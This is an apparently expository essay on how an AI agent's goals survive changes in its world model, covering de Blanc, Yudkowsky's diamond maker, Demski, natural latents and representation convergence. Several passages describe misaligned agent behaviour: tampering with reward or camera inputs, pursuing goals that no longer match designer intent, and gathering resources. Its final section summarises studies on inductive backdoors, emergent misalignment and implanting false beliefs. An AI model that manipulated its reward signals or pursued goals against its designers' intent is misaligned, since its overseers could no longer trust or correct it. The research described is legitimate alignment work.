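His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. This method can get stuck at maps that no small change improves, and it found several such maps. The table gives φ from the best of ten runs, with the utilities from applying φ and then the old utility function.

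| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each new utility is an average of the old ones, weighted by the probabilities in its row. Only new location 5 corresponds to the old right end, so the agent goes where its designers would have wanted.

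The map φ depends heavily on what the agent sees. If φ had matched new location 4 with the old right end, the old model would have predicted that the agent sees the right end from there. The agent never does, so the divergence would have been infinite. The map is less certain in the middle of the corridor, where the locations all look alike. If the goal had been to stand at the second location from the left, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The middle location would be worth about half as much as the goal, although nobody had chosen that value.

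De Blanc points out that translating a location into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of the old model's locations, where even the middle two return to themselves about 85 per cent of the time. But location 3 in the new model returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time, less often than it turns into either neighbour, because the new model makes a distinction that the old one cannot represent.

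A more recent definition allows only translations that preserve all of the old description. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an ontology as a way to describe each possible case by a list of numbers, one for each feature. A "linear ontology translation" is a linear function that turns the new list into the old one exactly in every case. For example, the old list might contain the number of coins in a house. If the new list contains the numbers upstairs and downstairs, adding them is such a translation. If it contains only the coins' total weight, and coins differ in weight, no such translation exists. De Blanc's procedure would still return its best map, even if that map was poor.

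He presents the procedure as a first attempt. It applies only to a certain class of finite-state models, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and actions.

### How much the evidence settles

The smaller of Colthurst's (2013) two quibbles with this approach is that the agent shouldn't have to construct φ, because the evidence that leads a scientist to a new ontology usually also shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity limited speeds to that of light, but it also gave rules for combining speeds and for calculating the effect of an acceleration. This is a fair description of what relativity did to speed. But the same theory offered two candidates for Newton's "mass", and the end of the caloric theory left nothing for "the amount of heat in a body" to correspond to. An agent with a goal about either would not have found its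 translation in the evidence.

Colthurst's bigger quibble is that even a correct φ can give the wrong utilities. Suppose an agent thinks that its world has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each at its own number. It then discovers that there are a hundred, ten for each old position. Applying φ and then the old utility function gives the first ten positions a utility of 0, the next ten 1, and so on. The agent would gain nothing by moving from position 10 to 19, although it presumably wants to get as far along as it can. Colthurst would prefer utilities that rise steadily, such as a tenth of the position's number.

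A comment under his post replies that de Blanc's φ gives probabilities, which can change gradually from one location to the next, so the utilities need not jump. In the corridor this works fairly well. If the old locations had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's φ would make the new ones worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, whereas a steady rise would be 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. But the smoothing is only a side effect of uncertainty about which locations correspond, so the utilities would jump again for an agent that knew exactly which new locations made up each old one.

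Colthurst's remedy is to start with a prior over utility functions, which says in advance how plausible each one is. It might favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. The agent then picks the most plausible function whose average over each group of new positions equals the group's old utility. (His own example just misses this condition, because a tenth of the position's number averages 0.45 too much in every group. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere would fix that without changing any choice.)

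The designers have to supply this prior, because physics doesn't contain one. Colthurst imagines a robot designed to be cautious about gambling with one resource. The robot later discovers a second resource, and its old goals may not determine whether it should be cautious with that one too. He thinks there is no predetermined right answer.

### An agent that makes diamonds

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the problem more precise by choosing a goal that seems easy to define. In *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website he set up for discussing AI safety and related subjects, he asks how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program may use unlimited computing power, which removes many other difficulties.

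The designers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately are, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents them. Ontology identification is the problem of making the agent's goal refer to diamonds despite these gaps in their knowledge.

Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, each carbon atom is an object labelled 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the 6s whose list consists of exactly four other 6s. Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Intuitively, it should identify the 6s with atoms whose nuclei have six protons, and count the ones bonded to exactly four others of the same kind. Yudkowsky calls this the utility rebinding problem and writes that nobody has even a candidate formula for solving it. De Blanc's criterion is arguably a candidate, but only for models about as simple as one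 of a corridor.

How the agent fails depends on whether it can replace its ontology. Yudkowsky considers an agent that can form hypotheses only about universes made of basic atoms. It can't believe in nuclei, but it still has to explain the results of nuclear experiments. Its simplest explanation would be that an enormous computer, made of basic atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. Its behavior in our universe would be hard to predict.

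A participant in an online discussion of such failures argued more generally that an agent with a fixed prior over hypotheses, and a utility function defined on those hypotheses, never abandons its ontology. When it meets new evidence, it either becomes more and more confused or models the evidence in the old terms. Its utility function still applies in both cases, but may no longer match what the designers meant. By the narrow definition, this agent has no ontological crisis, because its goal is always well defined. But unlike Dai's robot, which crashed, it would carry on with its plans even if they no longer served the designers' intent.

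The discussion was about how much harm a failed translation could do. The person who began it thought the most dangerous result would be a new goal that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard to notice. They thought an agent whose actions could no longer affect its utilities would probably do nothing. Others doubted that such an agent would be so harmless. They argued that an agent that sees almost no way to achieve its goal still has a reason to gather resources in case there is one. And if its main goal stopped working, a subsystem that managed its memory might keep running and end up directing the rest of the agent.

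Designers could meet the problem long before a machine discovers new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, rather than model every atom. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning anything new about what they are made of. Yudkowsky calls such a model a multi-level map. If the goal referred to the upper level, and the category of diamond stayed the same when the lower levels changed, the goal could survive the change, much as people can keep talking about furniture when physics is revised. He knew of no mathematical account of how an agent would reason with such a map, though researchers on natural latents have since looked for conditions under which two models share a concept.

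### Goals about what the agent perceives

An agent could avoid translation if its goal referred only to its own inputs. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way. It considers every computer program that might be generating its inputs, and acts to maximise the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. The set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. De Blanc objects that designers care about the changes an agent makes outside itself. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal instead.

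In the corridor, the two kinds of goal coincide because the agent sees the right end exactly when it is there. With diamonds they differ, because an AIXI whose goal was for its camera to show diamonds could build a device that took control of the camera and fed it pictures of them. Its designers could not easily give it the goal of making real diamonds instead. They can interpret the output of the programs it considers, which is a prediction of what the camera will record. But they have no general way to identify what represents diamonds inside such a program, even if it happens to contain a model of every atom.

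Yudkowsky suggests that the goal might refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Designers would then need a model in which they could look up causes, and a picture has several, including the camera and the person who pointed it. The agent could ask its programmers which cause they meant, but it would first have to find them in its model. If its goals described the programmers as made of carbon atoms and its model now contained only quantum fields, it would have the same problem.

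One critic, commenting on Arbital's page, thinks the difficulty comes from the toy example, which makes people want to define diamonds by hand. Everyone agrees that this would not work in a real system. A real system would learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from experience, and could relearn it by the same method under the new physics. The critic reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently raised the same objection. It is a good answer for ordinary diamonds, which would look and behave as they did before.

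The answer is weaker for objects unlike any that the agent learned from. An atom of carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Chemists settled how to count isotopes partly by deciding what they wanted to use the word "element" for, and the agent would have to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is still worth making. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know exactly which human mental abilities chimpanzees have and which they lack, and still not know how much to care about them. If programmers redefined "person" in terms of brain regions, they would also be deciding whether chimpanzees count as people, perhaps without noticing.

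### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky defends his advice that people should, by default, go on valuing things that turn out to have parts. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm whether or not anyone feels it. When scientists tell them that heat is the disordered motion of particles, they picture particles flying about, find that the picture doesn't feel warm, and might conclude that the universe contains no real heat. Yudkowsky replies that their emotions are attached to the picture of warmth they were born with, so a picture of particles doesn't stir the same feelings. The discovery hasn't made anything less warm, and he thinks they should learn to feel about moving particles as they have always felt about warmth.

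He chose heat because the two levels seem to correspond closely, but even here Joseph Black's distinction between the quantity of heat and its intensity leaves two candidates for what people valued. People who valued the quantity would want large lukewarm oceans, while those who valued the intensity might be satisfied with a few very hot sparks. Someone who had never drawn the distinction could not say which she had valued.

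Yudkowsky discusses a more obvious complication of the same sort. Suppose these people had also counted the "heat" of chili peppers as warmth, then learned that peppers and fireplaces are hot in physically different ways. They could go on valuing both, or decide that they had been wrong to lump them together and change how they feel about one. His default rule favours valuing both, but he allows that there may be reasons to depart from it.

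Yudkowsky also admits that dropping the value would be consistent. Someone who doesn't care about warmth doesn't want to start, and someone who values the motion of particles doesn't want to stop. A person still confused by the discovery could become either, and wanting to be consistent won't help her choose. Yudkowsky can only appeal to her existing intuitions and to the thought that it isn't very sensible to end up caring about nothing. This may well persuade a human reader, but a machine has those intuitions only if its designers gave them to it, so the designers can't count on it to preserve its goals unprompted.

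Values that rest on a false theory need different treatment. If people had decided that caloric made warmth good, rescuing that belief would mean looking for the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks they could instead go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory and attach those to the facts. He recommends the same to someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted and then stopped believing in God.

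In the thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) treats goals with a missing object as a special case, such as the goal of finding the sister of someone who has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems of different difficulty. In some, the model becomes more or less detailed, as when physicists moved from atoms to their parts. In others, the context changes, as when an agent has to learn that a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and very insulting in another. De Blanc's map suits the first kind better because it compares the structure of two models of the same surroundings.

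Yudkowsky acknowledges that going back to earlier feelings has a drawback. The Christian belief that God created souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Someone who discarded every moral conclusion reached through a factual mistake might discard the idea that all thinking beings have rights. Yudkowsky leaves open which moral theories a rescue should preserve.

### Valuing events instead of worlds

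In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) questions the assumption, mostly shared by the proposals so far, that utilities belong to complete states of the world. On what he calls the reductive view, such a state is a full description of the basic physical things. An agent that cares about beauty then needs a utility function that can detect beauty in a description of quarks. If the agent later learns that quarks are made of something else, it needs a new utility function.

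Demski would let the agent give utilities directly to events, which can be as coarse as "there is a table in the room". He takes the idea from a version of decision theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In their framework, probabilities and utilities both belong to propositions, and there need not be any complete description of the world underneath. The utilities only have to fit together according to an averaging rule. If A and B cannot both be true, then

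U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that a box contains an ordinary diamond, which the agent values at 10, and a 0.1 probability that it contains a carbon-14 diamond, which the agent values at 5. The utility of "the box contains a diamond" is then

(0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.5 = 9

An agent that doesn't know about isotopes can start with a utility of 9 for a diamond and act on it. When it learns that there are two kinds of diamond, it only needs to give them utilities that average to 9, rather than work out the value of a diamond again from particles. This is close to the insulation explanation, applied to a goal.

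Utilities of 10 and 5 satisfy the averaging rule, but so do 9 and 9, or 11.25 and 0. An agent can therefore keep the original utility of 9 whether it values both kinds equally or places no value on carbon-14.

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend the framework to agents that discover finer distinctions of this sort. An agent may change the value it assigns to a proposition after considering it more closely, but it may not expect the change to go in a particular direction. If it thinks reflection is equally likely to lead it to value the box at 8 or at 10, it should value the box at 9 now. They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. They illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange, until they notice that one mainly wants the seeds and the other the rind.

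Their theory covers distinctions within a proposition that the agent already has. It assumes a complete set of possibilities, including finer ones the agent hasn't thought of yet. Isotopes fit this well because the old category of diamonds divides into kinds. Caloric doesn't fit, because no flask contained any, so "This flask contains more caloric than that one" didn't divide into finer truths.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, agrees with Demski that the problem of ontology is real. But she wrote in a review of his post that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their utilities, and include a proof that the result gives useful guidance. Demski hoped to get this from logical induction, a theory of how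 to assign probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted, but Kosoy thought he had not shown that this was possible. She also denied that utility functions must be abandoned. Her preferred theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them and changes how the agent calculates expected values, although she says it also has caveats.

The question about language is the serious one for the diamond maker. It can value "the box contains a diamond" without mentioning atoms, but to know when the sentence is true, it must connect the word "diamond" to its current model. Demski's proposal preserves the number 9 but doesn't explain how that connection survives when the model changes.

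A later post, Demski's *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), comes closer to this difficulty. Demski asks what an agent should learn from a simplified model that is wrong in its details, such as the picture of electrons circling an atom like planets. He suggests treating the simple model's judgements as weak evidence. One judgement might double the odds of a claim from 2:1 to 4:1, raising its probability from 67 to 80 per cent. With an endless supply of such judgements, the better model would copy the simple one's mistakes, so he would limit their total influence. If the first judgement multiplied the odds by 2, the second by √2, the third by the fourth root of 2 and so on, together they could never multiply the odds by more than 4.

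In the diamond case, the agent would give its old model some weight in deciding what counts as a diamond, but would not always follow it. Demski thinks progress here would be progress on ontological crises, but he leaves the formal details unfinished and does not claim a full solution. His account requires the two models to make predictions about the same observations, as de Blanc's corridor did.

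### Whether borderline diamonds have a true answer

Some researchers have asked whether fully automatic translation is possible even in principle. Suppose a powerful AI predicts what will happen to a diamond in a vault under various plans. People can't follow the AI's model, so they want a second program, a reporter, that reads the model and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train the reporter only on easy cases, where they know the answer themselves.

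The researchers imagined a training method with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones. People could then add the new case to the training set and run the method again. By repeating this, they could start with a limited set of easy examples and eventually get a reporter that could answer every case. The researchers found this hard to believe, because extending a concept to strange cases seems to require knowing what people value, and the examples contained only answers to factual questions.

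A critic replied that they had assumed the most important point, that every case has a true answer. If something takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether the diamond is still in the vault. The reporter could label such cases ambiguous. A planner meant to keep the diamond safe could then choose a plan for which the answer was clearly "yes", without having to resolve the ambiguous cases.

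The researchers answered that telling which changes go too far requires knowledge of people's values. They described an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Its organs are all healthy, but the molecules in its food now have the wrong handedness for its body, so it starves. An owner who had never heard of handedness would see nothing wrong until the dog died. Rotating a dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond. A reporter would have to know what people want from diamonds and dogs to answer "yes" for the mirrored diamond and "ambiguous" for the mirrored dog.

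Under the critic's proposal, the reporter could label every unfamiliar change ambiguous, so it would not have to get both cases right. People would lose only some harmless plans, such as the one with the mirrored diamond. But the reporter would still need a way to recognise an unfamiliar change, and many obvious tests would miss the mirrored dog because the distances between its atoms are unchanged.

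## When two models of the same world share a concept

De Blanc's agent had to search for a map between its old model and its new one, with no guarantee that a good map existed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that if a concept meets two conditions, it is guaranteed to have a counterpart in every other model that makes the same predictions and belongs to a certain broad class.

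Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have very different internal structures, as Quine pointed out, so guaranteeing that they share a concept is not trivial. In practice, concepts seem to match better than this would suggest. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word.

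### Temperature in two chunks of gas

Suppose Alice and Bob each model a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two small chunks of the gas, some distance apart. If the molecules in one chunk are fast on average, so are those in the other. Alice and Bob each explain this with a latent variable, a quantity they don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. Alice's latent variable is temperature. Bob's could be something else that explains the connection equally well.

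A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the chunks if, for someone who knows Λ, neither chunk carries any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Temperature does this very nearly. Collisions scramble the motions of individual molecules, so distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

Λ is *redundant* if either chunk alone is enough to work it out, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

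Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature nearly meets this condition too. A cubic millimetre of room air contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average kinetic energy gives the temperature to within about 1.5 millionths of a degree, so Alice would get almost the same answer from either chunk. The old "amount of heat in a body" would fail the condition, because it can't be determined from the body's present state.

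Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that is both mediating and redundant a natural latent.

### Why Bob's model must contain temperature

Their main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose the redundant variable is temperature and Bob's latent is any mediator. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, the two chunks are independent, but both still always give the same temperature. If 20 °C and 21 °C were both still possible, the first chunk would sometimes give 20 °C while the second gave 21 °C, because they are independent. So each value of Bob's latent allows only one temperature, which Bob could calculate from it.

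Bob may describe the gas with quantum fields and have no word for temperature. His model still contains that information as long as it accounts for how the chunks are related. One advantage of this explanation over the insulation explanation is that it does not depend on which words anyone uses.

The theorem also has an approximate form. Let H(Λ′ | Λ) be the entropy of Λ′ given Λ, which is the average number of bits needed to specify Λ′ for someone who knows Λ. Let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the number of bits that the two parts still reveal about each other once Λ is fixed. Then

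H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The first term on the right is the error in mediation, and the other two are the errors in redundancy. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only a small error in the translation. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short algebraic proof along these lines, while Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams.

Alice doesn't know which latent Bob has chosen, and she wants to be sure that hers is a function of his. Wentworth and Lorell show that she can be sure if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" half follows from the main theorem. For the "only if" half, they point out that Bob may choose X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a valid mediator because someone who already knows everything about the first chunk can't learn more about it from the second. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone.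 Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

Suppose Alice's latent were the temperature together with the speed of one molecule in the first chunk. It would still mediate, but if Bob had chosen X₂, he could not recover that molecule's speed.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse, since Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's does not. If both are natural latents, each determines the other. The theorem doesn't give Alice a way to find the function that turns Bob's latent into hers. Wentworth and Lorell accept that speakers would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

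### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because it can be read directly from the first batch and usually guessed from the second.

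The average uncertainty in that guess is 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities, and for them the guess is uncertain by roughly one bit. With no error in mediation and at most 0.058 bits of error in redundancy for each batch, the theorem says that the bias determines the majority to within

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

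The true bound is half that, because the first batch reveals its own majority with no error at all.

The majority is not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. Someone who sees 900 heads in the first batch should expect about 900 in the second, and someone who sees 510 should expect about 510, but "mostly heads" describes both cases. The batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one bit. The exact bias does mediate, since it accounts for all the information they share, but no number of flips reveals it exactly.

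### How noise limits shared concepts

Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and the two parts are otherwise independent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows that a little noise can destroy it. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the same random bit, so the bit is a natural latent. If a fault then replaces Bob's copy with a fresh random bit one per cent of the time, their observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but they can no longer both work out any informative quantity with certainty. Almost any real measurement has some noise, so exact natural latents are very rare.

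A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how close two noisy views can come. It considers two measurements with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ. It also uses a looser test of redundancy, which measures how much the second view would add to what the first reveals about the concept. If a concept leaves the views with a remaining correlation of r, then for at least one view this error is no smaller than

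½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)] bits

A concept that explains everything the views share has r = 0. Its smallest possible error rises to half a bit as the views become nearly identical and ρ approaches 1. Leaving some of the agreement unexplained reduces this error. For nearly identical views, the best balance is at r = ½, where the mediation and redundancy errors are both about 0.21 bits.

According to the post, two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. For the gas, the difference is harmless. If Alice is initially uncertain of the temperature by about 5 degrees, two cubic-millimetre chunks share about 21 bits of information about it. The missing half bit is what she would gain by averaging two readings that are each accurate to 1.5 millionths of a degree. The loss matters more when the views have less in common. When ρ = 0.5, the views share only 0.21 bits, and a concept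 that explains all of that shared information has an error of 0.29 bits for each view.

Wentworth and Lorell's own test of redundancy is stricter, because one part must be enough to determine the latent's value almost exactly. In August 2025 they announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever a latent passes the looser test, another passes the stricter one with comparable errors. According to a note now attached to the announcement, one step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes counterexamples to a step in the argument, although its empirical evidence still favoured the conclusion. The note links to a new proof from August 2026. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result, but if the new proof is right, strict natural latents exist in more of the systems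 where researchers have found loose ones.

### When the two models disagree

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. This is a serious restriction for a theory of ontology shifts, since scientists usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something different.

The assumption requires Alice and Bob to agree only about the two parts in question. A caloric theorist and James Joule would have made different predictions about stirred water, but they could have agreed about two chunks of gas at rest. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who want their concepts to outlast their theories should look for natural latents in the parts of the world they already predict correctly.

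An earlier post in the same series, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), showed that small disagreements about those parts are a problem. In one example, a channel takes in a message of a million random bits and puts out another million. Alice is nearly certain that the output is a perfect copy, while Bob is nearly certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand trillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, and both meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

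Bob could quickly come to share Alice's view. If he compared the first hundred bits of the output with the input and they all matched, he would become nearly certain that the channel worked. His natural latent would then grow from nothing to a million bits.

Some readers of the post replied that this is how concepts ought to behave. One compared it to a short paper that decides between two theories of the brain and changes how researchers think about the brain. Another reply was that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis instead of deriving a single one from the mixture. Bob would then already have the concept of a transmitted message and only need to start relying on it. I find this persuasive for hypotheses that Bob has thought of, but it doesn't help a scientist whose theory is about to be replaced by one that nobody has imagined, which was Ruetsche's worry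 about effective theories.

The same writers later proved a weaker result for latents constructed in a particular way. It limits how far apart such latents can be when the predictions are close, but the limit gets looser as the number of variables grows, and they call it mediocre. In a reply under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they still say that the theorem isn't robust to approximate agreement on predictions. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that Newton's concepts have counterparts in relativity, even though Newton and Einstein agree very closely about a car.

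Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe. Suppose Bob describes the gas by its sound waves, each of which extends through the whole container. He has to translate his description into one about separate chunks before he can check whether anything mediates between those chunks.

Even with full agreement, many things that people care about may not be natural latents. A reader points out in a comment under *Natural Latents* that observations from ordinary sensors often don't determine the things that matter to people. The owner of the kitchen table wants the one that belonged to her grandmother, not a replica. If the replica is good enough, no part of either table shows which is which, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model of the tables' wood and shape will represent the difference.

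### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect different minds to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent contains the least information that explains how the parts are related, so a system with limited capacity benefits from keeping it and discarding the rest. It can also be inferred from any of the parts, so a system that relies on it can still work when some of its inputs are missing. If this is right, separately trained neural networks should come to represent the world in similar ways.

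In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations of data become more alike, even if one network learned from images and another from text. A representation here is the list of numbers a network produces from an input. Lists from two networks can't be compared directly, because their lengths differ and their entries have no common meaning, so researchers compare the relations between inputs within each network.

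One common measure is neighbour overlap. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, she finds the 10 others that an image model represents most similarly. She does the same for its caption with a language model and counts how many of the 10 match. If the two models' representations were unrelated, about 1 per cent of the neighbours would match. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

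Later tests suggest that the answer depends on the measure. Neighbour overlap compares only which inputs each model places closest together, while centred kernel alignment compares the whole pattern of similarities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected both measures for similarity that could arise by chance. Neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in kernel alignment disappeared. The paper therefore limits the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods.

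*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that limit. It finds that larger models also match more closely in the overall structure that links distant inputs, but this trend weakens, both locally and globally, when the test requires the distances themselves to match. It finds the same pattern for videos and text. Two such models would both place dogs closer to wolves than to lorries, but not necessarily by the same amount.

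Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain part of the conflict by ranking the criteria from weakest to strictest. The hypothesis is that models agree by the strictest criterion, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. They also question the correction for chance, because researchers often compare many layers of two networks and report the best match, and correcting that maximum can itself remove the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

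### Translating without a dictionary

Translation provides a more direct test, because a word's proposed counterpart is either right or wrong. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues built bilingual dictionaries without any translated texts. They used word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program derives from how people use each word. Treating each list as a point, they lined up the two languages' sets of points by shape alone, and they report that this worked even for English and Chinese.

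*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does something similar for whole texts. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without training on any text embedded by both. In one test, vec2vec translated an embedding and ranked 8,192 candidates from the second model by how close they were to the result. The correct text came first 99 per cent of the time. Untranslated embeddings did no better than chance.

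The same test shows why a high similarity score can mislead. Another method, based on optimal transport, produced embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the correct ones (1 means the same direction), not far below vec2vec's 0.80. But the correct text almost never ranked first, and its average rank was about 2,774.

Vec2vec's success is good evidence that these text models share a structure that a program can find without knowing what any of the numbers mean, as de Blanc hoped his agent could. It is weaker evidence that any intelligent system would arrive at that structure. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, and the models had all learned from human writing. People choose what to write about and photograph, and they describe it with their own concepts, so models could converge on a human picture of the world even if other pictures would be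 useful too. Training a network on data from a very different source, such as measurements at the scale of molecules, would help show whether the shared structure depends on those human choices.

None of these studies tested whether the shared representations meet the conditions of mediation and redundancy, so they don't show that networks use natural latents. Most also compared how models represent fixed images and texts, but to pursue a goal, an agent needs a model of how actions change the world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question of whether models converge on how actions change the world as "largely unexplored".

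## Language models whose knowledge is changed by training

Developers often change existing language models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of data. A new theory of atoms changes little of what people say about tables, but nothing in the design of a language model similarly protects one part of its knowledge from changes to another. The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce its answers about birds, history and arithmetic, so training that changes its knowledge of one subject can affect its knowledge of the others. Developers have to run tests to find out whether this has happened.

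### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to birds, the model often answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers also trained models on modern bird names for comparison. Some of those models' answers remain unexplained, so modern names may not be a neutral control.

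The training changed only the names the model used for birds. The old and new names refer to the same birds, so using the old ones implies nothing about the date or the telegraph. But the people who used the old names lived in the nineteenth century, and the model had probably learned that connection in its earlier training. Writing like someone from that period may have been an easier way to fit the new data than memorising a list of exceptions. People can keep a word and drop the inferences that went with it, as they did with "the wind blew down a house", but in the bird experiment the model's inferences changed along with its words.

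Similarly, training a model on bad advice in one subject can affect its answers on others. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on what researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model on conversations in which an assistant gives harmful medical advice, then asked it eight harmless questions on other subjects, 100 times each. Another model graded the answers and judged about 15 per cent of them coherent but clearly at odds with human interests. With training on risky financial advice, the figure was 17 per cent.

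A developer who tested only bird names or medical advice after these updates would have missed the wider change. The tests need to include subjects absent from the training data. They also need a comparison model given the same amount of training on ordinary data, because fine-tuning on any data can have side effects.

### A false law of gravity

Researchers also implant false facts in a model to study how it behaves when it treats them as true. A common method is to train the model on thousands of invented documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for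 24 claims, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so doubling the distance between two bodies makes the pull four times weaker. Under an inverse-cube law, it would be eight times weaker. This need not affect everyday predictions. If the new law gave the same pull as the old one at the Earth's surface, a cup falling off a table would land at almost exactly the same moment as before, because a metre of height hardly changes its distance from the centre of the Earth. But the Moon is about 60 times as far from that centre as the cup, so the Earth's pull on it would be 60 times weaker than it really is. The Moon would need about seven months instead of 27 days to circle the Earth at its present distance, and a slight disturbance would send it spiralling inwards or outwards.

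The false law alone doesn't determine these results. If it gave the right pull at the Moon's distance instead, the Moon would keep its month and the cup would fall much too fast. Slocum and colleagues recognised this kind of gap, asking for example whether the Earth's year would change length or some mechanism would preserve it. They wrote long descriptions partly to settle such questions. A model trained on the bare law would have to fill the gaps itself, much as an agent with an explicit goal has to choose among several translations of that goal.

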